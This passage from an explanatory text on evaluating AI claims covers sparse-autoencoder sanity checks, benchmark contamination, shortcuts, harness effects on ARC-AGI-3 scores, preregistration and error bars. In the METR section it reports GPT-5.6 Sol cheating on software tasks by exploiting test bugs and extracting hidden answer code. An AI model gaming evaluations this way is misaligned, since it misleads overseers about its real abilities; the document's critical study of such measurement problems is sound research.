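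Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They studied trained models such as Google's Gemma-2-2B, but fixed part of the SAE at random values or kept it close to them. These handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on the usual measures:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
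| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also created artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

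However, some of the handicaps were mild. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). In a space with thousands of dimensions, most features are almost at right angles to any random direction, so such an SAE can still learn a good deal. The description scores also come from a single run, so the difference between 0.87 and 0.90 has no error bar.

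The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns also depend partly on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those values. For one part of the model Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, different runs shared only 30% of their features. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

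Defenders of SAEs can reply that these results discredit the scores and not the method. Heap and colleagues say this too, and they found a difference that the standard scores missed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as features for abstract concepts would, while features in the random models continued to respond to one or a few words. A description like "the word 'Tuesday'" is easy to get right, which may be why random networks score so well. Earlier studies also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in a single-layer model and in models trained on chess games.

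*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that most of the proposed fixes for these problems, including random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one case at a time. This is its reply to the more general objection that better methods will fix the problems without any new statistical rules, and it is a good reason to make such controls routine. But the paper acknowledges that passing them is a low bar. A model that has learned only that place names ending in "-ville" tend to be French or American would beat its random copy at predicting coordinates, even though few people would call what it has learned a map.

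### Changing the representation

If a model uses a representation, changing the representation should change what the model does. The best-known example is a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, and used probes to find the state of the board in its activations. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. This was evidence that the model used the representation, which probes alone could not have provided.

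Gurnee and Tegmark tried something similar on a smaller scale. They looked for single neurons whose weights resembled the direction their probe had found. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they held one such "time neuron" at different values while the model predicted the decade in which a famous song, film and book had appeared. This could change each prediction. They did the same with nine other neurons from that layer for comparison. By the formula above, beating nine comparison neurons gives a p-value of 0.1 at best. The experiment is decent evidence that the neuron affects these three predictions, but much weaker evidence that the model relies on a timeline.

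They also switched off two space neurons and two time neurons and, for each, listed the ten passages where the model's predictions worsened most. Without one of the space neurons, the model was worse at predicting "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". But most of the passages for the time neurons end just before the title of a song or album, where the model has to predict a name, not a date. The title may depend on the date, but every neuron has ten worst passages, so these lists need to be compared with those of ordinary neurons.

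Removing a pathway that a model normally uses may have no effect, because networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and cites studies in which several incompatible explanations fitted the same network equally well. An intervention can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which makes an irrelevant pattern look important. Causal methods have produced explanations even for random networks, and Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs were as good at editing a model's output as fully trained ones. A successful intervention is therefore evidence that the output depends on the changed activations. Showing that these activations are the model's map also requires showing that changing other, equally large parts of the activations doesn't have the same effect.

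### Testing what carries over to new tasks

People who know where cities are can use that knowledge to estimate a distance they have never read about, or to guess which of two towns has the colder winter. Keyon Vafa and colleagues built a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They train a model further on small amounts of data from a new task that depends on the structure it is thought to have learned, and look at how it generalises. A model that has learned the structure should treat situations that share it alike, even if they look different.

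In their main example, they trained a model on the simulated orbits of planets, which it predicted very well. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the formulas that best described them varied from one sample of solar systems to another. The model had apparently learned shortcuts that were good enough for orbits. In Othello, their models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because a model can contain the state of the board without relying on it for other tasks.

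To test the world map, a researcher could invent a radio transmitter near Lyon, tell the model how strong its signal is in 20 towns, and ask about 200 others. A model with a usable map should predict weaker signals further away, including across borders. A model that represented only countries would predict much the same signal for all of France. Gurnee and Tegmark did not run such a test, but in preliminary experiments their models had trouble with basic questions about relations in space and time unless they could reason in several steps. The coordinates were evidently in the activations, but the models could not easily use them.

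Failure on such a test is not conclusive either. Twenty examples may be too few, or the further training may damage an existing representation. Researchers can check for this by giving the same task to a model that receives the true coordinates as input. If that model also fails, the task is too hard, and the result is not evidence about the map. Success is easier to interpret, but it supports only the claim that the model can apply its geography to the kind of task in the test, which is far short of general intelligence.

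## Testing claims based on benchmark scores

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's activations, so most claims about its abilities rest on its scores. For the hypothetical model that answered 280 of 400 questions correctly, one good rival explanation was enough to make the test weak. A researcher who has listed the rival explanations therefore needs a further test for each one, where the ability would produce a different result from the rival explanation.

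Four rival explanations for a high score come up most often. The model may have seen the items in training (contamination). The items may contain shortcuts, cues that give away the answer. The answer key may be wrong. Part of the score may also be due to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues use the formula "LLM + Harness" to define an LLM that can act.

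### Contamination and faulty items in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code, then writes a change that must pass tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

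OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

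The 59.4% is the share of flawed problems among those OpenAI had picked as most likely to have flaws, not in the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody can solve those 82 without inside information, a model without it can score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room for real progress.

Because the audit covered problems that o3 tended to fail, it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct solutions, which lower scores, but could easily miss tests that accept wrong ones, which raise scores. Checking whether a score is too high therefore requires examining the model's successes too.

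The faulty problems helped detect contamination, since a model without inside information should fail them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) for memorized details of every problem. GPT-5 varied its approach over 15 turns per problem, and all three models reproduced details that could only have come from training. Gemini returned wording from a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and might have revealed some of them, so another model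 checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the published examples.

This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI goes further and concludes that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. The evidence for this is weaker, because the post doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. A model may also remember a fix that it could have worked out anyway.

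Researchers can measure the effect of contamination directly by testing models on new items. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did up to eight percentage points worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. Contamination had raised some scores, but it accounted for only a small part of even the most inflated ones. Those models are long out of date, and a result for school arithmetic doesn't transfer to bug fixes, but the same design would work for newer models and for bug fixes.

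Test items are no longer new once someone publishes them, so the organisers of the ARC reasoning benchmarks withhold some of their tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that they report top scores only on these. OpenAI switched from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, on which its questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The research institute Epoch AI still lists results for the old benchmark, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

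### Shortcuts and altered items

New items don't help against shortcuts if their writers repeat the same habits. An easy first check is to hide the part of the question that a solver should need. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues did this with a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another. A simple program given only the second sentence got 67% right, about twice the rate expected from guessing, because the item writers had used certain words more often for certain answers.

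A benchmark can contain a shortcut that a particular model doesn't use. To find out whether a model relies on a shortcut, researchers alter the items so that the shortcut stops working while the task stays the same. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao did this with a test of understanding arguments on which the language model BERT had scored 77%, only three points below untrained people. They noticed that words such as "not" often gave away the answer, so they added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. This made each such word appear equally often with right and wrong answers. BERT's best score dropped to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

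Most alterations are less clean than this one. Sühr and colleagues note that even reordering the answers can change a model's score. It also isn't always clear whether an altered item tests the same thing as the original. This problem is central to a dispute about analogies.

*Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. The answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. GPT-3 matched or outperformed the students on most of the problems, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired a general ability to find analogies.

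But puzzles like this have been in print since the 1980s, and the alphabet appears throughout the training data. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in 2023 that GPT-3 failed on simple variants with an invented alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell rearranged 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols, and showed solvers the new order. For example, if *e* and *m* trade places and *a b c d* changes to *a b c m*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k e*. People did about as well as they had with the normal alphabet. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse, although they could usually name the next letter in the new alphabet when asked.

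Webb and colleagues replied the same year that the new alphabets also made the task harder by requiring solvers to count positions along an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did.

This is a good reply to the charge that GPT-4 could not find the rule, because the model still had to work out what to count even if code did the counting. It is a weaker defence of the original comparison with students, who had no code. The evidence also came from GPT-4, while the original claim was about GPT-3.

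In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also from 2024, Lewis and Mitchell then extended their tests to three of the four kinds of problem. One kind was a grid of digits with a gap, normally in the bottom right corner. The models did worse when the gap was elsewhere, but not when symbols replaced the digits. Solving a grid with a moved gap doesn't require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, so Webb and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this result. In another kind, which asks which of two stories is more like a third, the order of the answers affected the models' choices but not people's. On harder letter puzzles, however, people and models differed less, because both did badly with the normal alphabet as well as the altered ones.

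Most plausibly, these models could find some analogies but depended more than people do on a familiar format. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are no guide to current systems. The results are still a good reason to use several unrelated alterations, because a single one can add an unintended difficulty. Testing people on the altered items helps to catch such difficulties, but it would not have revealed the counting problem, since counting is easy for people.

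### The harness and GPT-6 Astra's two scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, find out what the goal is and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a level counts as

(human actions / AI actions)²,

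up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. People can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, used a plain harness so that scores would reflect the model and not the engineering around it. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. As a result, Sol could see its recent moves but not why it had made them. When OpenAI kept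 the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, a feature it calls compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 was tested on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, and with the plain harness. The choice of games matters too, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness.

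When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it in both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
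|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six scores, and they come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. More computation can't explain the gap, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none. Perhaps without private reasoning it wrote more of its thinking in the notes, which it could reread later, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

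According to ARC Prize, the Standard score shows how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

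TNW's headline goes too far the other way. A harness can contain a solution. The Decoder reports, for example, that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had built for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's harness doesn't seem to contain a solution, because its features are available to anyone who uses OpenAI's programming interface, and Astra did well on games that ARC Prize had not published. Sol, with much the same features, reached only 38.3% on the public games. The 99.9% is therefore a result of the model and harness together.

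The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rejects harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings, as long as testers report them along with the cost. This is a sensible distinction. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness. That requirement is defensible, but it is hard to see why a system should have to work without remembering its own reasoning, since people remember theirs all the time.

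OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, meaning that it had reached the top of the scale. According to TNW, OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on this score. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, which was consistent with the foundation's warning at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also admitted that it had wrongly predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

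Other results have made the 99.9% look less exceptional. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, although it doesn't say how much game-specific knowledge was built into the harness. It also reports that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In the firm's tests, Astra improved on long knowledge-work tasks but did worse on others, such as banking support. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets. The like-for-like improvement on ARC-AGI-3 still stands, but how far it extends to other tasks depends partly on which tasks a tester includes.

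Another rival explanation is that the developer trained the model on many puzzles of the same type without seeing the test. Neither unpublished games nor a different harness can rule this out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this with Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of similar games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning considers this consistent with training on the genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Astra could also have been trained this way, since it too came out after the format was public.

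### When the result is a failure

It would have been at least partly wrong to conclude from Sol's 7.8% that it couldn't learn from experience. The best-known dispute over what a failure proves concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

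On small puzzles, models without the extra reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones the reasoning helped, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made hardly any difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning, and many readers took the paper as proof that the models couldn't reason at all.

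Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. He later said he had written it as a joke and it contained errors, but two of its objections deserve an answer. The first was that the lists of moves were too long for the models' output limits, and that some outputs ended early with a note saying so. The second was that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river, and no one can be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there too. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the scoring still counted these cases as failures.

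As a rough calculation, if each move takes ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191 moves). The first objection is therefore decisive for the largest puzzles, but accuracy was already close to zero at ten disks, whose 1,023 moves would fit easily.

Small slips are another possible cause. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, it solves the whole puzzle with a probability of

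0.999^(2ⁿ − 1).

This gives 97% for five disks, 36% for ten and less than 2% for 12. Accuracy would seem to collapse even though the model's reliability on each move had not changed. However, Shojaee and colleagues observed that models sometimes made an error within 50 moves on 15 disks, even though they had made more than 100 correct moves on ten. A constant error rate would not make errors come earlier in a larger puzzle.

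Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they mostly succeeded. This gets around the output limit, but it also changes the test. Many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so contamination is an obvious rival explanation for this success. The models had also failed even when the prompt included the method, so knowing the method was not the main difficulty.

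Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked a model to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the output limit no longer mattered, and it still struggled at around eight disks. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzles require hardly any planning. Puzzles of that size have a solution only if the boat holds at least four, and then a simple routine works: two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and so on. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that needed 31 moves. The three-pair puzzle has an 11-move solution, so impossible puzzles don't explain that failure.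 Shojaee and colleagues suggested that River Crossing puzzles of this size were rare in the model's training data, which would fit the dependence on familiar material that Lewis and Mitchell found in older models.

After these corrections, the evidence supports the claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long or unfamiliar sequences of moves, but not the claim that their reasoning was an illusion. Developers have since replaced all of these models with far more capable ones.

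### Matching each rival to a test

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that the invented model, which answered 280 of 400 problems correctly, can solve at least 65% of unseen problems of the same kind. The first four rows of the table concern this claim. The last two concern the opposite kind of claim, that a model lacks the ability to solve long puzzles because it scored zero on them.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
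|---|---|---|
| The model saw the items in training. | Write 400 new items of the same difficulty after its training has ended. | It scores 60% or less on the new items. |
| The items contain cues to the answers. | Add mirror items on which the cues point the wrong way, and give both versions to people too. | The model drops towards chance, while people do as well as before. |
| The answer key is faulty. | Have experts re-mark a random sample of the model's right and wrong answers. | The corrected score is clearly below 65%. |
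| The harness did the work. | Run a much weaker model in the same harness, and the original model in a plain one that preserves its memory. | The weaker model also scores about 70%, or the original drops far below 65%. |
| The solution was too long for the output limit. | Ask for the same solution a few moves at a time. | The model solves the puzzle. |
| The puzzle had no solution. | Remove the impossible puzzles and test solvable ones that need as much planning. | The model solves them. |

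## Fixing the analysis before seeing the results

Testing a rival explanation still requires choices. Someone who gives a model 400 new problems has to pick a prompt, decide whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts, and decide how to handle problems that turn out to be ambiguous. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the scores may choose whatever favours the claim, even if they don't intend to mislead. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the researcher publishes a dated record of the hypotheses and the planned analysis before knowing the results.

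### How free choices weaken a test

The students who explored charts of sleep and shopping data reported many false patterns, partly because they made many comparisons. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of false ideas at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each becomes 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%. This works only if the researcher counts every test, including those that found nothing.

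Trying many prompts has the same effect. A model with a true accuracy of 65% has about a 1.8% chance of scoring 70% or more on 400 independent problems. If a researcher tries 20 prompts that make no difference to the model's accuracy, each on its own 400 problems, the best score has about a 30% chance of reaching 70%, so the severity of "accuracy exceeds 65%" drops from 0.98 to about 0.7. If all the prompts share the same problems, their scores will tend to rise and fall together and the drop will be smaller, but a reader can't tell how much smaller from the best score alone. Trying several metrics or model versions has the same effect, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, does too.

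Researchers can search for the best prompt as long as they then run the winning prompt again on fresh problems and report that score.

Researchers can also pick the hypothesis after seeing the data and present it as a prediction. Lakens (2019) discusses this practice, known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), in a draft on the value of preregistration. For example, a researcher might look at a model's scores on 20 kinds of problem, notice that it did well on family trees, and write a paper about its "social reasoning". The data could not have contradicted this claim, because the researcher chose it to fit them.

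Not every search does this kind of damage. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) gives the example of searching a database for a match with a criminal's DNA. If each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching falsely, a search of a million people has only a 0.1% chance of producing any false match. OpenAI's search for memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified was similar. A model was very unlikely to guess the exact text of a fix by chance, so a match was good evidence of memorisation however many problems OpenAI had tried.

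### What the plan should contain

This is what a researcher might write down before testing the claim about the 400 problems:

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model solves at least 65% of unseen problems of this kind. |
| Items | 100 new texts with four questions each, all written after the model's training ended |
| Prompts and tools | The full text of one prompt, the versions of the model and harness, and the tools the model may use |
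| Scoring rule | A correct answer in the wrong format counts as correct. An answer obtained by exploiting the test software counts as wrong. |
| Exclusions | Drop a question only if two experts who have not seen the model's answers both call it faulty. |
| Sample size | All 400 questions, one attempt each, with no extra runs after a look at the scores |
| Refuting result | The whole 95% interval lies below 65%. If the interval includes 65%, the claim stays open. |

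The last row is easy to forget. Lakens stresses that researchers should describe their analysis and also specify when they will conclude that their prediction was wrong.

Lakens and colleagues, in a definition that Mayo quotes, require a plan that is "demonstrably created without access to the data". This is harder to demonstrate in AI research than in most medical research. A drug trial can take years, so a plan with an early date must have come before the results. But anyone can run a model on a public benchmark in an afternoon and register a plan the next day, with the results already in hand. The date is convincing only if the researcher could not have had the results yet, for instance because nobody had written the questions.

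### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes 50% of the time, not how long the model can keep running.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR (2026) means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

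| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR already had a rule to count cheating as failure. It also published the other two estimates and said none of the three was robust. Without a rule made beforehand, an enthusiast could have reported 270 hours and a sceptic 11, and each could have defended the choice. A plan settles which figure is the main result and stops anyone from picking one for its size.

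Fixing the analysis in advance can't settle which figure is closest to Sol's real ability. An attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting all such attempts as failures assumes that it never could have, and counting them as successes assumes that it always could have. The true figure probably lies between these two estimates, which differ by a factor of at least 24. Leaving the attempts out isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a capable model. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

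A more detailed plan could have helped. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a plan might require a second run with clearer instructions if cheating exceeds some level. It might also require METR to fix the flaws the model exploited and rerun those tasks. But any such rule depends on detecting the cheating. Even under METR's standard rule, the interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide for a precise claim about what Sol can do.

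METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time-horizon test.

### Error bars

Most scores on question-and-answer benchmarks are reported without a confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set and recommends reporting the standard error with every score. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 280 correct answers out of 400, the score is 70% and the interval runs from about 65.5% to 74.5%.

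This assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the same text usually aren't. If every group has m questions and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of roughly

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √2.5, or 1.58, and the margin grows from 4.5 to 7.1 points. The 400 questions carry as much information as 160 independent ones. The interval runs from 62.9% to 77.1%. Because it includes 65%, the claim would remain undecided under the plan above, whereas a researcher who ignored the groups would have reported that the model had passed.

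The correction can be large. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small language model on school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

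In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the correlation within a software project was typically only about 0.03. A researcher therefore can't assume a standard value such as 0.5, but can often estimate the correlation from earlier results. Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems to predict how much a 40-task score would vary if the tasks came from fewer projects. For a typical new system and tasks from at least two projects, the prediction was within 3% of the measured value.

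Comparing models requires a different calculation. Suppose a second model scores 65% on the same 400 questions, and treat the questions as independent again. If we compare the scores as though they came from different questions, the difference is 5 ± 6.5 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. But models tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, a question-by-question comparison gives 5 ± 4.6 points, a range that excludes zero. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever possible. The analysis plan should specify which comparison will be used, because the choice can change the conclusion.

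The number of questions also needs to be fixed in advance. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. Under the same assumptions, a benchmark with 400 questions has that chance only for differences of about 4.7 points or more.

Error bars don't prevent every mistake in interpretation, as Miller's own example shows. An invented model called Dreadnought beats another called Galleon on two of three benchmarks, but the only statistically significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead in mathematics. Miller writes that a careful analyst would tend to conclude that Galleon, not Dreadnought, is better overall. But differences that aren't significant may still be real. Dreadnought leads by an average of 1.1 points across the three benchmarks, with a margin of error of 1.8,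 so the results don't show which model is better overall.

Miller's intervals also become unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model answers all 20 of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero, as though its accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. One alternative they recommend is a Bayesian interval that assumes all accuracies are equally likely before the test. It runs from about 84% to nearly 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and is almost the same as Miller's for 280 out of 400.

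Other Bayesian work addresses variation in a model's answers to the same question. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) estimate how often a model would succeed on each question if asked repeatedly. Their interval covers only this variation between runs, so with enough runs it would shrink to almost nothing, even on a benchmark of 30 questions. Miller's interval also covers the choice of questions. A researcher therefore has to decide, before choosing an interval, whether to make a claim about only the questions in the benchmark or also about others like them.

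Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is easy to follow but can hide a real difference. For the models that scored 70% and 65%, the ordinary intervals overlap, although the paired comparison separates the two models.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, save computation by using the results so far to decide which question to ask again. On two benchmarks for AI agents, this took 43–44% fewer runs than dividing the runs evenly among the questions. They point out that their Bayesian estimates remain valid when the data guide the sampling, whereas Miller's intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. Mayo's objection to stopping at a convenient moment still applies, but both sides could accept a plan that states the stopping rule and how often that rule leads to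 a wrong conclusion in simulations.

### Lakens on preregistration and severity

Lakens argues that the point of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was. If researchers only wanted to avoid fooling themselves, and had perfect memories, they could make a mental note of the planned analysis. Publishing the plan lets others compare it with what the researchers did.

He illustrates this with an invented study. The researchers predict a linear relationship between two quantities, find none, and report a curved one instead. A reviewer who has seen the same curve in other data considers this a fair test. The reviewer then looks at the raw data and the study's plan, and discovers that the researchers stopped collecting data early and that only one of eight ways to calculate the main measure gave a significant curve. The reviewer now thinks the researchers probably selected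 the result. Both judgements were reasonable given what the reviewer knew at the time, and the plan helped to correct the first.

On this account, preregistration doesn't make a study better, and it may even reveal that the study was worthless. Readers can sometimes judge a test well without a preregistered plan, for example when there is only one way to analyse the data.

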